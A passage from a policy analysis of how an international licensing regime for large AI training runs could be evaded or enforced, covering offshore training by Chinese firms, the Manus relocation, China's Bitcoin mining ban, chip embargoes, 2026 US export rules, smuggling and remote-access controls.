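The argument also barely applies to companies that do not exist yet. A founder who expects to be refused a license can register abroad from the start, before the company has any assets to freeze. Redwood Research doubts that what departing researchers remember would let them compete with the leading American labs, and that seems right for now. But an unlicensed training run can break the agreement without beating those labs, and the computation needed for any given capability keeps falling.

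### Chinese training in Southeast Asia

The closest real case involves companies based in China. Alibaba and ByteDance, two of the country's largest technology companies, have been training their latest language models in data centers across Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report carried as The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Offshore training increased steadily after April 2025, when the United States restricted sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia made specially for China. The companies typically lease capacity in data centers that non-Chinese firms own and run. This was legal under US export controls, because the Trump administration had scrapped a Biden-era rule meant to close the gap. (A US rule on remote access followed in November 2026.)

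Only part of the work moved. The companies kept their headquarters in China, and Chinese law stops them from sending private data abroad, so they have to train in China when a client wants a model adapted to its own records. For inference they were increasingly using Chinese chips. DeepSeek, another leading developer, trained in China throughout. It had no need to go abroad because it had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the American bans and was working closely with Huawei on Chinese replacements.

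The logistics of training abroad can be simple. Asia Times, citing a June 2025 Wall Street Journal report, says four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 Nvidia servers at a Malaysian data center. They do not appear to have broken any law. If each server held eight H100s, a common arrangement, they had about 2,400 chips. That cluster would pass the 10^24 ceiling in the MIRI drafts in about 12 days and reach 10^25 in about four months.

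Chinese companies' training abroad is good evidence that training can take place far from the company that orders it. It is weaker evidence about what would happen under a licensing agreement, because those companies went abroad for better chips, not looser rules. Beijing has urged them to buy domestic chips but does not appear to have obstructed training abroad. The host countries welcomed the business, and US rules allowed it. A developer that went abroad after being refused a license would face opposition from at least one government. But if that government relied on inspecting data centers at home, its inspectors would find no violation.

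### What happened when Beijing objected

A second Chinese company, Manus, tried something closer to a full move. It makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as coding and market research. In July 2025 it closed its offices in China and moved to Singapore, where its parent company re-incorporated. Crellin (2026) explains in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* that this let it avoid both American limits on investment in Chinese AI and Chinese limits on taking intellectual property and capital abroad.

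Beijing reacted only when Meta announced in December that it would buy Manus for about $2 billion. In March 2026 officials summoned the two founders, who lived in Singapore, to a meeting in Beijing and then told them they could not leave China, according to a Financial Times report cited in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). In April the government ordered the parties to undo the sale. By then Manus employees had joined Meta's AI team and investors had received their money, Gordon (2026) reports in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*. Manus announced in August that it would operate independently again.

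So a home government can reach a company's founders even after the company has moved abroad. But Beijing took five months to react to the move and nine to issue its order, while a large training run takes about three. Manus was also easy to move because it built its product on other companies' models and had no training cluster of its own.

Since then China has made leaving much harder. New regulations on outbound investment took effect on 1 July 2026. Since 15 September, exit rules have allowed officials to stop citizens from leaving the country over risks to industrial or technological security, according to IANS's *China's new 'digital iron curtain'* (2026). Some leading AI staff at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek already needed permission to travel. In *怕都跑去美國？*, 黃馨慧 (2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that officials have extended this requirement to the spouses and children of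 some executives.

In October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed export restrictions on unpublished AI models. 荣智慧 (2026), in *跑不了了,中国"AI禁令"震动全球*, reports that the restrictions would apply to a model that used at least 10^26 operations of training compute, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten most capable. They would cover foreign ownership, licensing the technology for use abroad, and installing the model in another country. Customers abroad could still use Chinese models over the internet. The draft would not require permission for a training run, but officials could perhaps apply it to offshore training if they decided that sending an unpublished method to a rented cluster was an export.

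China has now done roughly what Redwood Research expects the United States to do. It took about a year and a case that embarrassed the government. Gordon suggests that Chinese founders may respond by setting up abroad from the start, which none of these rules can easily prevent if the founders are already there.

### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

In 2021 China banned Bitcoin mining, another power-hungry kind of computing. Miners run specialized machines that compete to solve numerical puzzles and earn new bitcoins when they win. The network's total computing power is called its hashrate and is measured in exahashes per second (EH/s). China had by far the largest share of it before the ban, so the ban is a natural experiment in what happens when a major host country bans an industry.

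The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated each country's share from location data supplied by mining pools, groups of miners who share their earnings. The first four columns below combine figures from *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021), *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) and *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022). The last column uses figures from *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026), which relies on a different method, so small differences between the last two columns mean little.

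| Share of global hashrate | Sept 2019 | April 2021 | Aug 2021 | Jan 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | 0% | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | 1.6% |

China's share of global hashrate was falling well before the ban, so the ban did not cause all of the later shift. But global hashrate fell by 38% in June 2021, roughly China's share at the time. It had almost fully recovered by late December and set a new record in February 2022, because miners had shipped machines out of China and miners elsewhere had added their own.

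The zero for August 2021 is misleading. China's reported share jumped back to 22% in September, and nobody could have built that many hidden sites in a month. The Cambridge researchers think many miners had kept operating in secret, using foreign proxy servers to disguise their location, and stopped hiding it once the first shock had passed. Similar tricks probably explain why Germany and Ireland appeared to have several percent of the world's mining but hardly any known mines.

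Hidden Bitcoin mining has continued in China five years after the ban. Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* describes miners in Xinjiang using electricity that the region cannot send elsewhere, and local governments with more data center capacity than they can fill. China had 14% of global hashrate in October 2025 by one estimate and 15% to 20% by another. It is still the third-largest mining country, although Philpot reports that enforcement in Xinjiang is reducing its share.

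Kazakhstan had cheap power and a border with China, and its government regretted the cryptocurrency-mining boom almost immediately. Electricity demand rose by 6.1% in 2021, compared with the usual 2%, and the energy minister blamed mining for most of the increase, according to the government site pm.kz (2022). During a series of blackouts, DCD (2021) reported that the country's 50 registered miners used about 600 MW. Officials thought unregistered miners might be using twice that amount, according to Fortune (2021). The total would be 1,800 MW, or 12% of the country's available generating capacity. Kazakhstan's president complained that the state received practically no financial return from mining.

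Kazakhstan's grid operator began rationing power to miners, then cut them off for the last week of January 2022 (CoinDesk, *Kazakh Crypto Miners Cut Off From Electricity Supply Until End of January*, 2022). Old power stations also kept failing, and the large regional blackout that month apparently began with a short circuit in Uzbekistan. The government still raised taxes on mining and went after unregistered operators, and Kazakhstan has since dropped out of the top ten mining countries.

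### What carries over to AI training

Some of this applies to AI fairly directly:

- A ban in one country can move an activity without reducing it for long. Mining recovered within about six months because other countries were open to it.
- Most of the growth went to places with good conditions for business. The United States gained more than any other country, helped by cheap power, available sites and friendly laws in some of its states. A host with no AI rules but an unreliable grid or a high risk of sanctions would have trouble attracting a serious developer.
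- Mining sites can become AI sites. Philpot counts more than $70 billion in contracts that listed mining companies have announced for AI and other high-performance computing. The machines are different, but the land and the grid connection are already there.

Other features of mining do not fit:

- Anyone could buy mining machines, and China still allows companies to make and sell them. Advanced AI chips need export licenses for many destinations.
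- Mining machines barely need to communicate, so miners can scatter them across small sites off the grid. Most large training runs still need thousands of closely linked chips, which are harder to hide.
- A mining site needs technicians. A lab needs researchers whom its competitors, and usually its government, know by name.
- Beijing wanted the miners to stop and had little reason to care if they left. A member of a licensing agreement would be trying to prevent the run wherever it took place.
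- Kazakhstan's power shortage came from mining on a scale of gigawatts. A 42 MW cluster, enough for a 10^26 run, would have used about 2% as much electricity as the miners did.

The most worrying difference between mining and training is that a developer that finishes a run has a file it can copy and take home. A miner earns money only while the machines are running, so Kazakhstan could end the business by cutting the power. Kazakhstan tolerated its new miners for roughly half a year, which would have been long enough for a 100-day training run. Members cannot rely on a host changing its mind, because it may do so only after a run is finished.

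### How strict the agreement is

Economists generally find that strict environmental rules push polluting industries into countries with laxer rules, known as pollution havens, but that the effect is modest. Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, studied US trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. Net imports grew most in the industries where pollution control costs had risen most, but for the average industry, these rising costs accounted for only about a tenth of the growth in trade. Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005), in *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, found that the effect was larger than average in industries that can move easily and in trade with developing countries.

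Environmental rules usually add little to a company's costs, so companies rarely move factories to avoid them. A license that takes a month and requires a safety assessment would be a similar burden, and most developers would probably put up with it. But a developer that was refused a license could not do the training run at home, however much it spent. Belfield's proposal would therefore create much less pressure to move than the MIRI drafts, which for developers of large models would be closer to China's ban on cryptocurrency mining. Training is also unusually easy to move for a business of its value, as the engineers in Kuala Lumpur showed.

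Moving can also make the original harm worse. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance cites research suggesting that China's ban on Bitcoin mining increased Bitcoin's environmental footprint. Similarly, a training run that moves to a haven may have worse security and less testing than it would have had at home. The licensing authority therefore has a reason to impose conditions rather than refuse applications where it can, since a developer that accepts conditions stays under supervision.

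### The case for letting developers leave

Some people think governments ought to face this pressure. *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI*, published by Human Progress, a project of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that countries should compete for AI companies as restaurants compete for customers. It draws on the example of flags of convenience, where shipowners register vessels abroad for lighter taxes and rules. Panama, Liberia, the Marshall Islands and Hong Kong now account for over half of the world's merchant shipping capacity, and the American share has fallen from 50% in the 1950s to 0.57%. The article warns that American licensing could drive AI companies abroad in the same way, and says Singapore, Estonia, the United Arab Emirates and El Salvador would welcome them.

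The shipping comparison, like the tax-haven analogy, overstates how easily developers could move. The argument about power is stronger. A licensing authority can be slow, wrong or captured by the companies it already licenses, and a developer that cannot leave has little leverage over it. The powers that Redwood Research describes would work just as well against a company fleeing political persecution as against one fleeing a safety rule. A developer stuck in the open-ended reviews that the MIRI draft treaty allows might have a good reason to leave, and a country that took it in might show that the authority had been too cautious.

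Competition between restaurants works because customers eat the meals they choose. But if a dangerous model escapes from a data center in a haven, the host state has collected the rent while people everywhere face the consequences. The strength of the argument for competition between regulators therefore depends on how dangerous the training runs are. Developers' option to leave is a useful check on a bad regulator when a model's failures would mostly hurt its own users, but if the model could help someone start a pandemic, a single permissive state could undo the caution of all the others.

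If an agreement stops developers from moving to non-member states, it should replace some of the protection that being able to leave gave them. It could set a firm deadline for licensing decisions, allow appeals to a separate body, and require the licensing authority to publish how many training runs it refuses and why. Member states could also compete on speed and cost, as long as they all met a common safety minimum.

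### Signs that a move is under way

A member government can watch for most of the early signs in ordinary business records, but no single sign proves much. New capacity abroad may have an innocent explanation, since Alibaba and ByteDance also use data centers in Southeast Asia to serve customers there. Several signs together would justify asking questions if the developer has a reason to avoid the licensing authority.

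1. The developer changes its legal structure. It re-incorporates its parent company in a non-member, or transfers intellectual property to a new subsidiary there. Manus moved openly, five months before Meta announced the purchase.

2. It stops applying for runs. A lab that withdraws an application, or files none for its next model while it continues to hire and raise money, is either changing its plans or training somewhere else.

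3. Someone leases more capacity than local customers can explain. The tenant may be a subsidiary or a little-known intermediary. Blocks of 4 to 50 MW deserve attention, as do Bitcoin mines whose owners are refitting them for AI.

4. Hardware sales shift. Canaan, a maker of mining machines, earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024, which gave away the return of hidden mining despite the official ban. Server makers' sales by country could be just as revealing, if members required them to report where the machines end up.

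5. Key people relocate. Only a small number of engineers know how to run a large training job. A week in Kuala Lumpur may mean nothing, but several of them taking long postings in the same city, with their families, would be hard to explain as routine.

6. A model appears that no approved run can account for. Members should compare the compute that a new model probably needed with the runs on their register. This may be the most convincing sign, but it comes after the training has finished, when the developer already has the weights.

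National electricity figures are much less useful. Kazakhstan's cryptocurrency miners showed up in them because they used perhaps an eighth of the available supply. The extra demand during a hot week could easily hide a 42 MW cluster.

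## Withholding chips from states that do not license

A developer can rent a building, hire engineers and buy electricity in almost any country, but advanced AI chips come from a supply chain that five governments could close. Members of a licensing agreement could therefore refuse to sell chips to states that do not license training. The United States already has most of the legal powers for such an embargo, but it uses them mainly to keep chips from China and to reward friendly governments. Many countries can buy as many chips as they like without supervising any training runs.

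### How an embargo would work

Belfield models the Secure Chips Agreement on Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. Members of the chips agreement would likewise not export advanced chips to states that do not comply with safeguards set by the proposed International AI Agency. A state that refused could still buy phones, laptops and ordinary servers, and exporters would reconsider the ban if it later complied.

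Only the five main suppliers (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) would have to take an active part in withholding chips. Other members would mostly have to promise not to resell. Belfield's list of chokepoints includes silicon wafers, chip design software, the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and advanced optics.

Suppose a company in a non-member state wants 29,000 H100s, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. It would run into a series of obstacles:

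1. It orders from an American chip designer, which has to apply for an export license. US officials see that the agency has not certified the buyer's country, and they refuse.

2. It tries to have the chips shipped straight from a factory in Taiwan, so that they never touch American soil. The foreign direct product rule covers this case. It extends US export controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology or equipment, which includes practically all advanced AI chips. Taiwan, as a member, would also refuse under its own law.

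3. It approaches a dealer in a member state who already owns chips. Members keep a registry that gives each chip a unique number and records every transfer from the factory to the scrapyard. The dealer would have to report the sale, and officials would block it.

4. The dealer ships the chips anyway and reports that they are still in the warehouse. An auditor then asks to see a random sample. Belfield would hold the last registered owner responsible for any chip that is missing.

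Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start the registry: Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most advanced chips. The omission of AMD is surprising because it sells AI chips to the Gulf, but TSMC would at least count those chips as they left the factory.

Belfield also expects random audits to catch a serious diversion, since a frontier run needs so many chips. The arithmetic supports this for big runs. Suppose a dealer's records list 100,000 chips, but the dealer has secretly sold 2,900 of them, enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP. An auditor who asks to see 100 chips, chosen at random by serial number, has a 95% chance of finding that at least one is missing (1 − 0.971^100). If the dealer has sold only 290 chips, enough to reach the 10^24 ceiling in the MIRI drafts, the chance falls to 25%, and the auditor would have to check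 about 1,000 chips for a 95% chance. This assumes that the dealer cannot forge serial numbers or borrow chips for the audit.

In Belfield's plan, members would build the registry, add the audits, require security features in the chips (perhaps including location checks), and only then withhold chips from states outside the agency. The early steps would help to enforce existing export controls, so governments could take them without waiting for a treaty. But potential havens could keep buying chips while members take these steps, and an embargo does nothing about chips that suppliers have already delivered.

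### The AI Diffusion Rule

The closest any government has come to rationing AI chips worldwide was the US Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, days before leaving office. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by a Washington think tank, describes how it divided the world into three tiers:

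- Tier 1 consisted of 18 close allies and chip-producing partners, such as Britain, Norway, Japan and Taiwan. They could buy without limit.
- Tier 2 was nearly everyone else, including India, Israel, Switzerland, Malaysia and the Gulf states. Each country could import 49,901 H100-equivalents in total through 2027.
- Tier 3 was China, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo. American officials would normally refuse every application.

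Companies could avoid the country caps by becoming approved operators. A company from the United States or another Tier 1 country could qualify by meeting 19 requirements, such as those on cybersecurity, staff vetting and record-keeping. It could then build in Tier 2 countries without asking permission each time. American companies, however, had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country. A Tier 2 company could also apply and, if it met the security standards, install computing power equal to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. Officials would look closely at whether it had cut China out of its supply chain.

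The tiers roughly followed alliances, but Poland, Portugal and the Baltic states were all in Tier 2. CSIS thinks the additional test was whether a country would enforce re-export rules as strictly as the United States does. The tiers did not depend on whether a country supervised AI training, so Norway would have had unlimited chips even if it did not check how anyone used them.

Of the US chip rules discussed here, the closest to a licensing agreement was a requirement that approved operators notify the authorities when they trained an advanced model. Officials worried that a subsidiary might run a job above 10^26 FLOP and send the weights to China. But operators only had to report a run and did not need permission for it, and the rule applied to companies rather than the countries that hosted them.

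The caps also left room for large training runs. According to CSIS, the rule aimed to keep Tier 2 countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which it defined as 10^26 FLOP. But a country could have completed a 10^26 FLOP run in 58 days by putting its full allocation of 49,901 H100-equivalents into one cluster, at the 40% efficiency assumed for the 29,000-chip cluster. A buyer could also get up to 1,699 H100-equivalents outside the cap with only a notification. That many chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in less than six months.

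On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to repeal it, two days before companies would have had to start complying. These dates come from *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, which audits the government for Congress. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the change to protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The formal repeal took effect eighteen months after the announcement, on 19 November 2026. It left the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips in place, so a future administration that wanted an embargo would still have the most important legal tool.

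The AI Diffusion Rule put export controls on the weights of advanced models trained on American-controlled chips, but exempted weights that the developer published. CSIS had warned that this exemption gave labs in Tier 2 countries a reason to publish. Embargo designers should try to avoid creating that incentive. Publication is about the worst result for a licensing agreement, since anyone could then copy a model that no authority had approved.

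### Who could buy chips in 2026

The Trump administration replaced the tiers with a set of separate decisions about particular countries. By December 2026, the rules for a shipment of advanced AI chips depended mainly on where the buyer and its parent company were:

| Buyer's location | US export rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Most US allies and many other states | No license requirement, unless the parent company is from China or another arms-embargoed country |
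| United Arab Emirates | No license requirement for the government and approved companies; other buyers need a license |
| Saudi Arabia | License requirement |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | License requirement, except for companies with US headquarters |
| China | Case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200; presumption of refusal for better ones |

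Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, presumed that it would refuse such sales to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP, about a third more than an H100, if their memory bandwidth is also below a set limit. The seller must certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before the chips are shipped. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

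These conditions protect American supply and keep certain users out, but they do not require anyone, including the Chinese government, to review a training run. The policy mostly reflects an interest in selling chips as long as American customers come first. It is hard to call it a reward for alignment with Washington, because US chip controls were designed to hold China back.

US companies sought permission to send more than 3.4 million chips to Chinese companies in the six months from December 2025, and BIS approved 879,868, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026). The Pentagon believed some of the buyers had links to the Chinese military. If each approved chip did the work of one H100, the total would be enough for thirty clusters of 29,000. However, the approved chips may not all be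 delivered, and Beijing has urged Chinese companies to buy domestic chips.

### The UAE and Saudi Arabia

In July 2026, the United States lifted the license requirement on advanced AI chips for the UAE's government agencies and a list of approved companies. The reasons given in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) are almost all military or commercial. They include Emirati help against Iran and its allies, the UAE's role as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. The notice also praises the UAE's controls on exports of sensitive goods, but these restrict where goods go, not what anyone trains.

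Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the approved companies include G42 and Core42 from the UAE, along with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The two Emirati companies must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their status. The UAE is also the only country in its new trade category that is outside the multilateral export control regimes.

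The logs, audits and inspections that Chavez expected from US licenses for the Gulf are now less likely, because an approved company no longer needs a license for each shipment and American officials lose a regular opportunity to set or tighten such terms. Officials can still limit what an individual company may import, and BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE. But a former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the administration would have no more room for internal debate about companies such as G42. If the United States joined a licensing agreement and the UAE did not, Washington would have to take back a privilege it had only recently granted.

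Saudi Arabia is outside the UAE's new category and still belongs to a group of countries that US rules single out over missile technology, for which chip exporters need a license. Even so, HUMAIN already has AMD systems running for customers in the kingdom "and beyond", according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that HUMAIN added 84 MW to its plans with Nvidia in October 2026, including 50 MW for an unnamed American customer.

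The other 34 MW would power about 23,000 H100s, which could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about four months. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so the run would probably take less time. Saudi Arabia is therefore close to having the hardware for such a run even with the less favorable status. But because each purchase needs a license, American officials could still attach conditions about training, which is harder to do with approved companies in the UAE.

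### The five countries added in November

The rule of November 2026 went the other way for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exporters now need a license to send them advanced chips because, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), they present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. (The same rule restricts data centers anywhere that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.)

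Of the US decisions in 2026, this looks most like a measure against havens. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, tougher license requirements or a lower status in the export control system. Members of a licensing agreement could use the same penalties. But the evasion that concerns BIS is Chinese access to American chips. A Malaysian law requiring approval for every large training run would not entitle the country to an exemption from the rule. Malaysia would have a much better case if it kept Chinese customers out, even if it let everyone else train whatever they liked.

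The current rules therefore give potential hosts little reason to license training. A government can instead improve its position by buying American products, helping with a war, investing in the United States or removing Huawei equipment. Because the rules were designed for a different problem, a licensing agreement could not just reuse their list of countries. It would need its own test of who may buy chips, and the United States would have to apply that test to friendly states.

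### What a stockpile is worth

An embargo stops deliveries but leaves a non-member with the chips it already has. Belfield is not very worried about this, because chips are hard to stockpile and a company stuck with old ones falls behind the frontier. That is correct about competition, but whether it is reassuring depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent.

Suppose a non-member owns 29,000 H100s on the day the embargo begins and never gets another chip. Two things then happen at once. The rest of the world keeps building, so the frozen fleet's share of world computing capacity shrinks. Meanwhile training methods improve, so the same fleet can train a more capable model each year:

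Share of world capacity after t years = starting share ÷ g^t

Effective size of a 100-day run after t years = 10^26 × a^t

Here g is the yearly growth factor of world capacity, and a is the yearly gain from better algorithms. The table uses an assumed g of 2.5 and two estimates of a, threefold and sixfold a year, from Scher and colleagues and from Ho and colleagues. "Effective size" is the FLOP needed to train the same model with the methods available on day one.

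| Years after the embargo | Share of world capacity, compared with day one | Effective run, algorithms 3× a year | Effective run, algorithms 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 40% | 3 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 16% | 9 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 6.4% | 2.7 × 10^27 | 2.2 × 10^28 |

After three years, the fleet has lost about 94% of its share of world capacity, but it can train a model that would have taken at least 27 times as much computation on day one. Even if a tenth of its chips failed every year and nobody could replace them, the fleet would still gain about twentyfold at the slower rate.

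The leading labs would pull further ahead in the same period, because they would have better algorithms and more chips. If the agreement is meant to keep rivals behind, the embargo is working. But a model that can help someone build a weapon is just as dangerous when a better one exists elsewhere, although better models might help with defense. An embargo mainly delays such models. If today's most dangerous model took ten times as much computation as the frozen fleet can manage, the fleet would catch up with it in 2.1 years at the threefold rate and in 1.3 years at the sixfold rate.

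Withholding chips could delay a haven for longer than the table suggests. A haven benefits from better algorithms only if someone publishes or leaks them, or if its own researchers discover them, and a small fleet has few chips to spare for experiments. Gundlach and colleagues also found that some of the largest algorithmic gains were smaller for small training runs. If the leading labs kept their methods secret, a haven's algorithms might improve at well below even the threefold rate.

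Old chips also stay useful for longer than Belfield implies. Chip performance has doubled about every 1.9 years, according to Epoch AI data cited by CSIS, so a new chip is roughly three times as fast as one from three years earlier. A company that competes on price would have to replace its H100s, but a government that wants one particular model could keep running them if it paid for the electricity. DeepSeek's stock of Nvidia chips from before the American bans likewise stayed useful.

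A fixed cap shrinks relative to the computing power the leaders have, but better algorithms make it more useful every year. CSIS calculated that the Tier 2 allocation of about 50,000 H100s would cover only about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. It described this as a shrinking cap, but the smaller number of chips provides the same computing power. A cap meant to keep a country below a given level of capability would have to fall by a factor of three to six each year, and no government can lower a cap below what has already been shipped.

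An embargo would therefore achieve more if members of a licensing agreement announced the test for buyers before the biggest chip fleets in potential havens were in place. G42's expected allocation of 100,000 chips for a single year has at least as much computing power as 200,000 H100s, which could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP about every two weeks. Once those chips were delivered, refusing to send the next shipment would do little about them.

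### Smuggling

Some chips will get through even a well-designed embargo. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found diversion to be relatively small and insignificant, but that is harder to say now. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has acknowledged that smugglers got the company's chips into China, according to Arab News' *Nvidia chief admits chip smuggling to China* (2026), which reports on testimony to Congress.

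The best-known current case concerns Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore. In November 2026 the United States was about to put it on a trade blacklist because of its ties to an espionage investigation involving Nvidia, as Arab News' *US to blacklist Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal, source says* (2026) reports. House Democrats have asked for records on the investigation into possible chip diversion, and lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

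The dates in the Megaspeed case show how late enforcement can come, whatever investigators conclude about the company. Until 19 November 2026, exporters could send advanced chips to most buyers in Singapore without a license, so officials did not review those sales in advance. Blacklisting a buyer blocks future shipments but does not recover chips already delivered.

Nobody can count successful smuggling directly, but a small amount would be enough to matter. If one in every 300 of the chips that BIS approved for China were diverted, they could support a training run of 10^25 FLOP. A run of 10^26 would take about one in 30. Controls could hold back a whole country's AI industry, which needs hundreds of thousands of chips, and still fail to stop one project in a haven.

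Smuggling chips to a haven would be harder in some ways than smuggling them to China, which has many legal data centers, a large market for used servers and plenty of engineers who can repair them. A small state under a complete embargo would have few legal imports to hide illegal ones among, and 29,000 chips that arrived in irregular batches would be difficult to wire into one reliable cluster. But an embargo on all non-members would create many more borders to watch than the present controls, which focus on China. The registry and audits that Belfield proposes would help most here, because investigators could use them to find which member's dealer last held a missing chip.

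### Chinese chips as a second source

China is the only country outside the five suppliers with a serious AI chip industry. Belfield expected China to remain years, if not decades, from independence despite heavy investment. In its analysis of the AI Diffusion Rule, CSIS put Huawei at least one to two generations behind Nvidia in both chip performance and manufacturing capacity, and did not think Chinese companies could replace Nvidia in the short term.

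Chinese chip designers also still have reasons to use foreign factories. US rules presume that certain advanced chips are meant for AI data centers unless the manufacturer can show otherwise, and the November rule narrowed the ways to do so when the designer is from a restricted country. The Bureau of Industry and Security says this lets the government oversee companies that try to use advanced chip production in third countries. The rule would be largely pointless if Chinese factories could already make everything those designers needed.

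Chinese companies sought 3.4 million American chips in six months and sent their training to Southeast Asia, which also suggests that domestic chips were too few or not good enough. As long as Chinese buyers want more chips than Chinese factories can make, exports will leave some of those buyers without chips, so large exports would be more a political choice than a commercial one.

But a haven does not need large exports. If a Chinese chip did half the work of an H100, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 58,000 of them and a run of 10^25 would take 5,800. At the threefold yearly rate of algorithmic progress, about 2,200 chips could match in three years what 58,000 can produce today. This estimate assumes that Huawei does not improve its chips, though it presumably will.

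American sales make this easier. A Chinese company that receives H200s needs fewer domestic chips, and Beijing could let the spare ones go to a friendly government. If all 879,868 approved chips arrived and each matched an H100, they would replace the computing power of that 58,000-chip cluster thirty times over. There is no sign that Beijing plans this. But members trying to maintain an embargo could not prevent it, because the foreign direct product rule does not cover chips that China makes with its own technology, and it would not deter a Chinese company that is willing to accept American penalties.

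### Why China's membership matters

Belfield expects an agreement among US allies that does not include China. Its members could still control nearly all of the best chips, but China would have about 15% of the world's AI cluster performance, or roughly a hundred clusters of 42 MW. All of those would keep running if members cut off deliveries. China could also become the supplier for every other state that did not want to license, including those under embargo.

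If China joined the agreement, a haven could get chips only from its existing stock, from smugglers or by building its own chip industry, which would take most countries decades. Beijing would also have a reason to act against Chinese developers who train abroad without approval, as it acted against Manus. Smuggling networks that now serve Chinese buyers would lose many of their best customers if licensed Chinese data centers could buy chips legally.

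That last point is also the main difficulty. China would be unlikely to accept inspectors and approvals for training runs while the United States kept refusing to sell it the best chips. Belfield argues that a Secure Chips Agreement would offer China a way out of the export controls, which the controls alone do not provide. Washington would have to use chips to get China to license training rather than to hold China back. It already gave away part of what it could offer when it approved sales in 2026 without asking for any supervision of training in return.

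## Controlling who may use data centers abroad

An embargo controls where chips go, but a developer can still rent chips from a third-country data center that bought them legally. In November 2026 the United States closed part of this gap with a rule covering Chinese customers. A licensing agreement could reuse most of that rule's text, but data center staff would then have to find out what each large customer is training.

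### Why renting was not an export

When a customer in Beijing runs a job on chips in Johor, the chips stay in Malaysia and the customer receives only the results. In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that supplying computing power over a network fell outside its export regulations, and confirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian data center could therefore rent a Chinese company chips that nobody could ship to China without a license.

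The gap matters even more for a licensing agreement, because the US government is worried about customers from a few countries, while members would have to worry about any developer without approval, including their own companies. A British developer that fails to get approval for a run of 10^25 FLOP could rent 2,900 H100s in a non-member state for 100 days. If the data center received the chips two years ago under valid rules, a new embargo would not affect them.

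Rented chips can be easier to control than exported ones, but only if the cloud provider cooperates. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that nobody can recall a chip after export, while a cloud provider can cut a customer off at any moment and knows how much computing power each customer uses.

### How the November 2026 rule works

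The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 as section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations (15 C.F.R. 744.24). It is an interim final rule, so it already applies, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027 and BIS may still revise it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which is unusual. Because of an executive order, the rule uses "Super Intelligence" where older rules use "Artificial Intelligence", and the term covers ordinary AI chips.

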